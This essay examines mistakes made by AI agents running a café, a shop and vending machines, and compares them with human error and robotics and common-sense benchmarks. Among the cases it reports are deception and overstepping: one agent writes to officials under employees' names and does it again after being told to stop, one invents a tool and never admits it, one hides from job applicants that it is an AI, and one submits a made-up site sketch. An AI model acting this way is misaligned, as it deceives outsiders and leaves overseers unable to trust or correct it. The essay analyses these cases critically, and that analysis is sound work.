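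One of the emergency orders arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. This is probably the delivery to a locked door that Nextgov/FCW's reporter heard about in June. If so, it happened while the café was still running on Gemini and is not evidence against GPT-5.5. The ordering problems continued under GPT-5.5. The agent asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. When the reporter asked for one, Grzelczak said the agent hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was unavailable too. That was a single visit, and the café may also have been short of money.

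The agents have also misjudged when staff are needed. The shop's agent scheduled too few employees for the weekend peak, according to bzh.life, and changed the plan after discussing it with the team. During the opening weekend, it had to look for cover at the last minute because of a gap in the schedule. Knowing exactly when a street is busy takes local knowledge, but most adults would expect a gift shop to need more staff at a weekend, and anyone would expect it to need somebody on the day it opens. In Stockholm, the agent booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the baristas. It could have avoided this by passing on what it alone knew. Nextgov/FCW doesn't report how the staff found out or whether 150 people would have fitted in.

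Smaller instructions can go wrong in the same way. The shop's agent sometimes tells an employee to check something in the back. The employee told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. The agent writes the staff schedule and has access to the security cameras, so it could have checked whether anyone else was there to watch the shop. Because the employee uses his own judgement, the mistake does almost no harm, but it may go unrecorded unless he tells the agent why he stayed on the floor.

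### Surroundings

The agent in Anthropic's office sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. At first this was a context gap, since the agent could not see the fridge and may not have known about it. Anthropic reports that the agent did not change what it was doing after a customer pointed out how foolish the price was. By then it had the fact it needed, so by McCarthy's standard it lacked common sense. A shop next to a free fridge does best with goods that the fridge lacks. The agent was able to find such goods. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products.

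The agent also made mistakes about the market the shop buys from, even though it could have looked up what it needed. It had a working web search but quoted prices for the loss-making metal cubes without doing any research. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Six cans sell online in the United States for $15. Delivery costs might have reduced the profit, but the agent should have done a search because the offer was more than six times the online price.

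The café agent had the opposite problem when it applied for outdoor seating, because it needed information that a search might not find. Its sketch had to match the pavement outside the café, including the width and anything that stood in the way. A barista could have measured this in a few minutes. The agent, which had never seen the street, drew a layout without that information and submitted it through the police's online service, which did not ask for BankID, the electronic identification that many Swedish services require. This comes close to fabrication, because a sketch in an official application implies that somebody has looked at the place.

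The police noticed, and the agent eventually obtained the permit. It is unclear from Willison's extract who supplied the details for the corrected sketch. The agent may have asked a barista for them, which would mean it had learned to seek a missing fact, at least on that occasion. But if someone at Andon Labs stepped in, the permit shows only that a person could fix the drawing.

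## What do agents get wrong about people, customs and their own role?

As well as making mistakes about stock, the agents in these trials have misjudged whether a customer was serious, who had the right to decide something, what a manager owes to staff and applicants, and what they themselves are.

Some of these mistakes show a lack of common sense, but others involve customs that a capable manager from another country might also have to learn. The evidence also differs, because Anthropic and Andon Labs chose which office incidents to publish, while a barista has described working at the café to reporters.

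### What counts as a serious offer

During Happy Hour at one of Andon Labs' vending machines, a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent added one for $1 to his bill, which already listed three tungsten cubes and a $10 bundle, and gave the new total as $14. A shop assistant might have played along with the joke but would not have charged him for a truck. The agent could have recognised the joke from the price alone, without knowing the customer.

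Ben's purchase of store credit looked more like an ordinary transaction, so the absurdity is easier to miss until someone adds it up.

| Stage | Cash Ben owed or had paid | Credit he held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's first reading of his offer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After he asked for $50 of credit per dollar | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| After he paid the $1,000 out of the credit | $0 | $49,000 |
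| After $13 of Happy Hour orders | $0 | $48,987 |

At Happy Hour prices, the remaining credit would have bought 48,987 items of any kind, including trucks. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was viable, the agent itself calculated a cost of about $493,345 for the goods against revenue of $40. It asked the company for guidance and, Andon Labs reports, eventually cancelled orders. So it could do the arithmetic but hadn't done it before making the offers. Even then, it listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although it had let him pay that sum out of his own credit.

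Fraudsters use similar patter to confuse human cashiers about how much change they owe. A new employee could lose some money this way, but the size of the sum would probably make them stop before it reached $49,000.

The agent made a less dramatic mistake with discounts in Anthropic's office. A staff discount normally goes to a small group, while everyone else pays full price. The agent offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who, as one of them pointed out, made up 99% of its customers. If they all used it, the discount would cut prices by almost 25% across the whole shop. An item that cost the shop $3 and normally sold for $3.60 would bring in $2.70, a loss of 30 cents. To cover the cost of its goods, the agent would have had to set its full prices a third higher than what it paid for them.

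A new employee might well copy a staff discount from a previous job, where it made sense, but the agent's response to the objection is harder to excuse. Anthropic reports that the agent called the objection an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A person who had understood the objection would probably have remembered it for longer, though one who only wanted to end an awkward conversation might not have. Both companies attribute much of this generosity to the models' training as helpful assistants.

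### Who may decide, and what the law allows

In the second phase of Project Vend, an Anthropic employee claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. The agent asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Anthropic reports that a colleague had to point out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone, and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. The agent backed down, adding that the CEO agent would have had to approve the job anyway.

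A new shop assistant might get the wage wrong, since $10 an hour is legal in some other American states, but very few would offer a customer a job on the spot. Most would report the thefts to whoever looks after the building. Anthropic has a security team, and the shop's agent had tried to contact it many times in the first phase for reasons unrelated to theft.

The onion contract is the clearest case of a mistake that an ordinary employee might also make. A product engineer asked the agent about a contract to fix the price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. The CEO agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. In January, the engineer would buy the onions directly and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed and actual prices. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60 (400 × $0.15), and the engineer would have owed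 the shop the same amount if they had fallen to $0.50. The CEO agent cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts.

Hardly anyone outside commodity trading has heard of that law, so missing it does not show a lack of common sense. But the contract would have been a poor idea even if it were legal. The shop would have handled no onions and charged no fee, so it would only have been betting on their price. An employee who knew nothing about the law might still have asked a manager before agreeing to such an unusual contract. Here the manager was the CEO agent, which called the idea brilliant. Anthropic observes that the CEO agent shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

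The shopkeeper agent mistook a vote on the CEO agent's name for an election of a new CEO. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and the shopkeeper agent believed them. The same employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper agent announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to restore the CEO agent.

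A new employee might accept a colleague's word about how a department had voted, but would be much less likely to confuse choosing a name for the boss with choosing the boss. The agent seems to have lost track of what the vote was for, and it didn't ask who had the power to appoint a chief executive. Andon Labs describes a similar mistake by an agent that created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. In both cases, the agent treated a customer's standing in a conversation as authority over the business.

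Sometimes the scaffold doesn't give agents the information that a person would use to check someone's authority. Andon Labs' connection to Slack once gave its agents only the names of users. People created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The company counts this as a failure of the scaffold. That is fair for the false identity, since a human shopkeeper could have phoned the real employee, but a request for a $5 MacBook is suspicious whoever makes it. The company required a person to make the final purchase, so nobody placed an order.

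### What staff and applicants can expect

Grzelczak, the café's barista, said in AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that his salary was good but that the agent did not respect his right to disconnect from work. It sent him messages at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases with his own money.

Plenty of human managers do these things too, but one who writes at 2 a.m. usually knows what time it is and may add that the message can wait until morning. The café agent wakes about every half hour to review its tasks and answer emails, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). If it does this all night, it may send some messages at odd hours simply because that is when the task comes up. The article is not fully reliable, since it also repeats a claim that the San Francisco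 shop was profitable. If it is right about the schedule, the owner could have the scaffold hold routine messages until the next shift. This would let the barista sleep, but it would not fix the agent's failure to understand why the messages bothered him.

Other incidents suggest that agents have a poor sense of other people's time. One evening, customers of a vending machine were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, and the staff were slow to respond. After a little over half an hour of silence, the CEO agent described the situation in its reasoning as a nuclear apocalypse that had annihilated the business. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, almost all useless. A person might have been annoyed, but would probably have guessed that the staff were having dinner.

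The café agent also often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it needs to cancel or change an order that it got wrong. One such email is understandable if a van is about to leave, but a supplier who receives them regularly will learn to ignore the word, even in a real emergency. Willison (2026) objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment and argues that a person should approve messages that affect outsiders.

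The forgotten holidays and the requests for money need different remedies. The agent received the holiday requests but lost track of them, so a shared calendar should prevent most of the trouble. Whether a barista should pay for purchases depends on how much he spends, how often, and how soon he gets the money back. Buying a carton of milk and getting the money back the next day is a normal favour, but a barista who does it every week is lending money to his employer. AFP does not report how much Grzelczak spent or how quickly he got it back. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AFP that examining such issues is part of the experiment, and that the company would have intervened if the agent had offered a bad salary.

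Grzelczak nearly dismissed the job advert as a joke, partly because it appeared on April 1. A human manager advertising such an unlikely-sounding job should have avoided that date. He then had a 30-minute interview with the agent. The shop's agent in San Francisco was quicker, offering some applicants work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes.

The more serious problem in San Francisco was that the agent did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. bzh.life describes a candidate who apologised for not being able to see her interviewer's face because the camera was off. The agent replied that she was absolutely right, and that it had no face because it was an AI. She had treated the agent as a person until then, and found out only because she mentioned the camera.

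The agent said it left this out of the advert because the information would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role", The Next Web reports. It was probably right about how people would react. But if the news would put many applicants off, it matters to them, and they should have it before they spend time on an interview. The agent understood what applicants would resent and withheld it for that reason, which shows that better knowledge of people will not always make an agent treat them better. Some human recruiters do much the same when they don't mention that a company is short of money.

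### Seventeen late arrivals

The dismissal at the San Francisco shop in August involved both forgetting and judgement. The agent had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the agent routinely forgave the lateness after losing the handbook from its memory.

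TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that the agent formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, and that the shop opened 68 minutes late on one day when the employee was working alone. The summary gets the year of the shop's opening wrong, so these details may also be wrong. If they are right, the agent overlooked both its own policy and the obvious fact that a shop can't sell anything while it is closed.

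According to The Next Web, the agent gave the employee increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no contractual action. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs believes a human boss would have dismissed the person much sooner. That is plausible for a small shop. Many human managers put off such conversations for months because they dislike them, but they would be less likely to forget having written the rules.

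The agent did not notice the pattern of lateness by itself, although *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. *And finally… misanthropic* (Scottish Legal News) reports that, after the company's reminder about the attendance rules, an Andon Labs employee also told the agent about the previous warnings. The agent first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting.

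The agent's first recommendation may have been the better one. When a manager has let lateness pass for months, staff can reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies, and many people would expect a clear final warning before anyone enforces it again. But the employee had already received warnings, and three late shifts out of every four is a lot to overlook. The right decision depends on what the employee was told in those warnings. An owner should worry that the agent's decision seems to have depended on how hard a person pushed it. Asking an agent whether someone is "really the right fit" also hints at the answer.

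Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Every model in the replay faced the same employee and history, which never happens in a live shop. However, The Star's article does not give the number of models or runs, and no human managers judged the same file. If the replay included the company's prompts, it measured how models respond to a hint from their employer more than whether they would have noticed the lateness themselves. A fuller test would give each model the attendance record without the hint and add a second employee with a good excuse for being late, since a model that dismisses both employees has not understood the policy.

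The Star says the shop ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whereas The Next Web says it was Sonnet 4.6. The shop started with Sonnet, and its founders had promised to keep upgrading, so it may well have been running on Opus by August. If the model changed during those months, a later model may have failed to recall a handbook that an earlier one wrote.

### What the agent is, and whom it may speak for

On March 31, 2025, the first shopkeeper agent in Project Vend invented a conversation about restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

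When employees reminded the agent that it was a language model and could not wear clothes or carry anything, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realised it was April 1 and invented a meeting at which security staff had told it that someone had modified it to think it was human, as an April Fool's joke. After giving this explanation to the puzzled employees, it returned to normal.

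Comparing this promise with human mistakes is not much help, because an employee who made an equivalent one would be claiming a body or an ability they don't have. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but mentions that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since the agent was talking to people through Slack when its instructions had described email. The confusion is also consistent with the model having learned to write from text by people, nearly all of whom could do physical things such as putting on a blazer. The practical risk is that a customer who believes the promise will wait for a delivery that never comes.

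Other agents have made less dramatic mistakes about their own abilities and role. One running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and leaving the final click to a person. It had no such tool. When the employee pressed it, the agent made up a name and a list of inputs for the tool, and it never admitted the invention, even when he raised the possibility of shutting it down. Another agent was asked by a customer with an imaginary $1 million budget to find new language-processing algorithms. It drafted an email to MIT proposing a licensing partnership and described its vending business as a "B2B services company". Andon Labs' reviewers stopped the email. A junior employee would probably have wondered why a customer was asking a vending business for algorithms.

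In the most troubling case, the café agent emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing office in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing again using a different employee's name. The PYMNTS report is based on Andon Labs' own account, which the company has little reason to invent.

The first emails look more like disregard of a norm than a gap in knowledge. The agent expected a human name to change how officials behaved, so it understood why the name mattered. Any current model can also explain that writing to an authority as somebody else is deceptive. The agent may have assumed that it could write in its colleagues' names, as assistants in many offices do for their managers with permission, and missed that nobody had agreed to it. But its stated reason was speed, and nothing in the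 account suggests that it asked.

The repetition looks worse, but it has at least three possible explanations. The correction may have dropped out of the context window, as the agent's old orders did. The agent may have taken it too narrowly, as an instruction to stop using one particular person's name. Or it may have understood the correction and gone ahead anyway. The change of name fits the narrow reading quite well, since an agent that had forgotten the correction might as easily have used the first name again. It also fits an attempt to avoid being caught. PYMNTS doesn't report the wording of the correction or the time between the emails, so its account isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

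Andon Labs could check its logs, which should show whether the correction was still in the context window when the agent wrote the second time. It could also replay that moment with a clear rule in the context, such as "never sign as a person", and see whether the agent obeys. If the agent still signs with a colleague's name, explaining the custom again is unlikely to help, because the agent is putting a quick reply ahead of a rule it has read. In the meantime, a scaffold that fixes the sender's name and signature on every email would address most of the risk whichever of the three explanations is right, though it would not stop the agent from introducing itself as a colleague on the telephone.

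## Would a human employee really avoid these mistakes?

In August 2025, after one of its agents added a Tesla Cybertruck to a customer's bill for $1, Andon Labs wrote that no human would ever make such a mistake. But in June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the vending machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

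Both statements could be true, because the earlier one is about a single absurd sale and the later one is about a whole job, done after a year of better models. But neither included figures for human performance. Getting those figures requires giving people the agent's task and tools and measuring their results, as Andon Labs did in October 2025 with a robot task involving butter.

### Passing the butter

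*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. At each step, the model looked at the latest pictures and a map, then chose one action, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or sending a Slack message. The robot's own software avoided obstacles, so the test mainly measured the model's judgement. The team tested five parts of a delivery separately and then the whole delivery.

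| Task | What counted as a pass | Average of six models | Best model | Three people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Drive to the exit and find the packages left there | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably holds the butter (one bag has a "keep refrigerated" label) | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the customer has left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
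| Wait | Wait, or promise to wait, until the customer confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole job | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Each model tried each task five times and got no credit for partial success. For the human baseline, three people controlled the robot from a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. They averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. The controls were designed for language models, which put the people at a disadvantage.

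The ranking of the leading models means little because the samples are small. Gemini's 40% is 12 passes in 30 runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 11. The paper doesn't report how often each person attempted each task. It also gives inconsistent figures for people's success at waiting for a confirmation, with 67% in the results and 50% in the limitations, while the conclusion gives 100% for social tasks in general. Even with the lowest figure, the human average would be 92%, so the discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between people and models.

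The models did worst on the tasks that involved another person. No model passed the absence task in any of the 30 attempts, although the robot's camera could show an empty desk. The waiting task went almost as badly. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then set off for its charger six seconds later, presumably still carrying the butter, since the robot has no arms.

The instructions may have made this worse. They told the model that everyone at Andon Labs was very busy and that it should ask questions only when necessary. The request was to deliver the butter and "head back to charge". Most people would understand that a delivery isn't finished while the goods are still on the tray, though a very literal employee might have left early too.

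Models also planned routes badly, repeatedly choosing points in a straight line towards the target even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, which the team put down to luck because failed moves happened to carry the robot around a corner. In the butter-bag task, the same model suspected the right bag, turned to get a better view, lost track of where it was and gave up. The scoring treats this as a failure, but checking before answering is a good habit and would have helped the café agent with several of its purchases.

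### Newer models in robots

Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published Butter-Bench scores for any 2026 model, so its 40% is a year old and probably too low for current models. The nearest recent evidence comes from tests on a simulated humanoid robot, the results of which Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released on November 25, 2026 (summarised in Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages in its way. This suggests that route planning has improved a lot, although the models had five practice runs at each task and a simulated warehouse is tidier than an office.

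The robot did far worse with its hands. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack. Similarly, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine leading models could control real robot arms, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish tasks in a practical number of actions. Dropping a plate is not a lack of common sense, so a low robotics score may be weak evidence about whether the same model could manage a café.

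Other results suggest that the models' judgement is better than their physical control. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a robot that Astra directed in a kitchen it had never seen. Someone asked it to fetch their medicine and throw out a spoiled carton. Nobody told the robot where the pills were, but it searched its stored pictures, found the right drawer and did both jobs.

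The researchers had first told that robot to explore the room, so it had the local knowledge that the café agent lacked when it bought the eggs. We don't know whether the robot would have looked around without being told, and the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The trials also deal mostly with objects and routes, so they don't establish whether a current model would notice that a customer had left their desk, which is where the 2025 models did worst.

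### Everyday questions

The best models now do about as well as people on written questions about everyday situations. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions, and a human baseline of 83.7%. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro led SimpleBench's table in November 2025 with 76.4%, and by June 2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9%. The website Tabbit lists September scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, which are second-hand but fit the trend.

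The models' three-point lead is too small to show that they are now ahead. The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, chance could move it by about five points either way. The questions also weren't a representative sample of daily life. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's creators wanted questions that were fairly easy for people but not for the models of the day.

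A much larger sample of people has answered a question that spread online in early 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a post on Mastodon by a user who had tried it on four chatbots. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

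Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, then put the question to 53 models ten times each. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five models said "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Altogether, the models were right in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%. Opper also had the polling firm Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", a higher share than for all but seven of the models.

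More than a quarter of the people gave the answer that "no human" would give. Some of them may not have been trying. According to a Hacker News thread, Rapidata explained that the questions appear inside mobile apps as an alternative to watching an ad, with no incentive to answer correctly. But carelessness could explain the whole result only if 57% of the 10,000 people tapped a button at random and everyone else answered correctly. Some people probably read the question and got it wrong or, as one commenter in the thread suggests, took it to mean something else.

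The best models' perfect scores also need some caution. A model that passes in a chat window could still fail inside a scaffold, because an agent never gets a question like this on its own. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of reasoning steps as its only instructions, and the model was right in all 100 trials. When the same steps were part of a working product's longer instructions, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

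Every model tested still fails many harder questions of the same type. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that each include something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, along with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5, which Andon Labs chose for the café in Stockholm, managed 45.5%. These figures don't measure how often such mistakes happen at work, because the team deliberately kept the requests that a strong model had failed. Nobody gave people the test, so we don't know how they would do.

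### People make silly mistakes too

People who work in shops make some of these mistakes too. They type 120 when they mean 12, forget what is already in the storeroom and repeat their last order, and break rules they have never heard of, as almost anyone might have done with the onion contract.

New employees also get a tour and some early corrections, which agents often don't get. The agents would look less foolish compared with an untrained stranger managing the café by email.

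Selective reporting also makes the agents look worse. News outlets on several continents report it when an AI buys too many napkins for a café, but not when a human owner does. The tests have a similar bias. The car-wash question became popular because chatbots failed it, and a puzzle that people fail and chatbots pass would have attracted much less attention.

Petersson's claim is weaker evidence than these points. He runs the company that operates the machines, and Lichtenberg's article includes no human results to support him. He was also talking about the vending machines, the simplest of the businesses, and in the same interview he called the café and the shop messier. Anthropic had been more modest even about the vending machines six months earlier.

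Before the conference where Petersson spoke, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo by asking it to buy things for the attendees. It refused a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, although a fake Slack profile had fooled another Andon Labs agent in 2025. But Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Lichtenberg reports that the goods arrived barely in time. An overworked human assistant could have made the same mistakes.

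### Frequency, kind and recovery

People who argue about whether a human would do better are often comparing different things. They may mean that humans make fewer mistakes, make different ones, or correct them sooner. An agent could compare well with a human in one of these ways and badly in another.

**Frequency** can only be measured by counting decisions as well as mistakes. If the café's agent really wakes every half hour, it has more than 1,400 opportunities a month to make a mistake, and the press has reported perhaps twenty mistakes since April. Many of those wake-ups probably involve no decision, and many mistakes probably go unreported, so the true rate could be high or low. There is also no human manager of the same café to compare it with. Apart from a human score in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, frequency data exist only for narrow tasks. The 2025 models failed far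 more often than people at errands with a robot, while the best 2026 models do about as well as people on everyday written questions.

The evidence about the **kind** of mistake is better, and it gives some support to the claim that no human would make it. Three strangers all noticed an empty desk that six models missed in 30 attempts. We can also be confident without an experiment that a shop assistant wouldn't sell a truck for $1. But the car-wash poll shows that a mistake that looks inhuman can be fairly common among people.

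Models' mistakes also repeat more consistently than people's. If you asked five randomly chosen people the car-wash question and took the majority answer, you would be right about 86% of the time, because those who are wrong are usually outvoted. One of the 33 models that failed all ten runs would almost certainly give five more wrong answers if asked five more times. This matters to an owner because many ordinary safeguards, such as a second signature on a large order, depend on the second person not having the same blind spot as the first. At Anthropic's shop, the CEO agent had the same blind spot as the shopkeeper agent.

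**Recovery** from mistakes may matter most to an owner, but it has the least evidence. A new manager who buys eggs for a kitchen without a stove would be embarrassed and probably never do it again. One agent corrected itself at once when a customer explained that he had said Olipop, not lollipop, but others brought back discount codes within days or kept asking an employee to pick up an electrical cover. These are anecdotes, and nobody recorded how human managers responded to similar corrections.

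These tests don't compare how well agents and employees recover from mistakes. SimpleBench and the car-wash question end once the model answers, and Butter-Bench cleared the model's context between tasks, so it had no chance to learn from earlier failures. The humanoid test let models practise and save instructions for themselves, but Laurente-Ticong gives no scores without practice, so we can't tell how much they learned. To compare recovery, someone would have to correct an agent and a new employee in the same words, wait a week, and then give both a similar decision, such as whether to order pancake mix for the kitchen with no stove.

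## Why do capable models make these mistakes, and what reduces them?

The models in these trials can set up supplier accounts and find a rare Dutch drink in minutes, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain why one of them bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The companies that ran the trials, and researchers who study agents in software and office work, have suggested more specific causes.

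### Facts that nobody wrote down

An agent works from text and the occasional picture. If a fact isn't written anywhere the agent can read, it has to ask or guess. Software projects are a good place to study this because a coding agent can usually read the whole project, so what it still lacks is largely what the people on the project never wrote down.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR (2025) gave 16 developers 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, one of which was that the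 AI lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change. Another said his team knew that a particular line had to stay in the program because of an odd case in the data, but that this was very hard to explain to the model.

This evidence is only the developers' testimony. METR's staff often asked them pointed questions and say they can't rule out bias, and nobody tested whether the AI did better once the missing knowledge was written down. The measured slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that it could no longer measure the effect reliably because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the tools look less useful than they are. The problem of unwritten knowledge may outlast the slowdown,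 since even a better model can't read what nobody wrote down, though it may infer more from the code.

METR found a similar problem when agents worked alone. In its *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without changes. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. Some of the code that passed still lacked documentation or fell short of the project's standards. METR (2026) had four maintainers review code by models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and reported that many contributions that passed a standard set of tests would not get into the project. Some of the projects' standards are probably unwritten, but many projects publish long guidelines for contributors,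 so an agent can also fall short by overlooking a rule it could have read.

Missing facts may also cause a smaller share of failures than the café's incidents suggest. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 website tasks, such as hiring a freelancer, and had a model play 44 invented users who each put the request in their own words. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions. In 59.9% of the 1,230 runs that scored worse than the original, the agent acted on what the user asked for but still got part of it wrong. Requirements that the user never mentioned accounted for the whole loss in only 17.1%.

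The 17.1% figure is probably too low for a real workplace. Li and colleagues cite a study with 451 people in which simulated users gave more complete initial requests than real users did. An agent can also see most of what it needs to know about a website by looking at it, whereas an agent working in a chat channel can't see the kitchen it is asked about.

### No view of the site

An agent that manages a place by email has to work out what the place looks like from what people send. This is why the café agent sketched a street it had never seen. Giving an agent a camera doesn't always prevent such mistakes. The robots in Butter-Bench had a camera and still failed to notice an empty desk, and the shop's agent in San Francisco was looking at a photograph when it mistook an electrical cover for a coaster.

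In the robot tests, the model had an accident on stairs even after the team gave it a fact it had lacked. It first tried to drive the robot down stairs, but began to avoid them once the team told it that it was controlling a wheeled robot. It still often couldn't tell stairs from a ramp in its pictures. When it moved closer to photograph some stairs and warn people about them, it steered badly and drove off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues add that nobody can list every physical limit for a more complex machine, so models will have to learn their own limits.

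The one model in Butter-Bench with specialised training for this did no better than the others. Google tuned Gemini ER 1.5 for "embodied reasoning", meaning reasoning about space and objects for a robot. It scored 27%, against 40% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gap between the two is only four passes in 30 runs, and the tuned model may be a version of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, since it responds at about the same speed. Three of its failures came from asking too many questions after the team told it to ask only when necessary. So the result doesn't show that the tuning did harm. But the tuned model failed every time on noticing and waiting for people, so there is no sign that the tuning helped there. The team suspects that a model would need examples of social behaviour from robots in real homes and offices. That seems plausible, but nobody has tried it on this test.

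### Events lost from the context window

Anthropic gave its first shopkeeper agent a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. Notes help only if the agent writes down the right things and looks them up at the right time. Once an order is no longer in the context window, the agent may not check its notes for it.

Andon Labs says this kind of forgetting likely caused the café's repeated orders, according to *The barista is human*, The Star's reprint of Brooks's report. Andon Labs hasn't published a test of this explanation.

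Agents also fail to use text that is still in the context window. In the car-wash experiments, a set of reasoning steps that worked perfectly on its own mostly failed inside a longer set of instructions. Li and colleagues conclude that their agents mainly struggled to carry what the user had said through a long series of actions. They didn't test that explanation directly, but it fits their finding that most losses came after the agent had begun to act on the request.

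A larger context window would help when text was lost before it reached the model, but not when the model received the text and failed to use it. The mistake looks the same from outside, but the owner can tell which happened by checking whether the earlier order was in the exact text the model received before the mistake. A short list of open orders and staff holidays that the scaffold inserts every time the agent runs should help in both cases, because it restores the facts and puts them where the model is less likely to overlook them.

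### Acting on the typical case instead of asking

Language models learn which things usually occur together. Most café kitchens can cook an egg, so if its instructions don't describe the kitchen, a model may plan as if this one can too. This habit is usually useful, because an agent that asked about everything would be more trouble than it was worth. But in the agent's plans, such a guess looks the same as a fact, and later decisions may rely on it.

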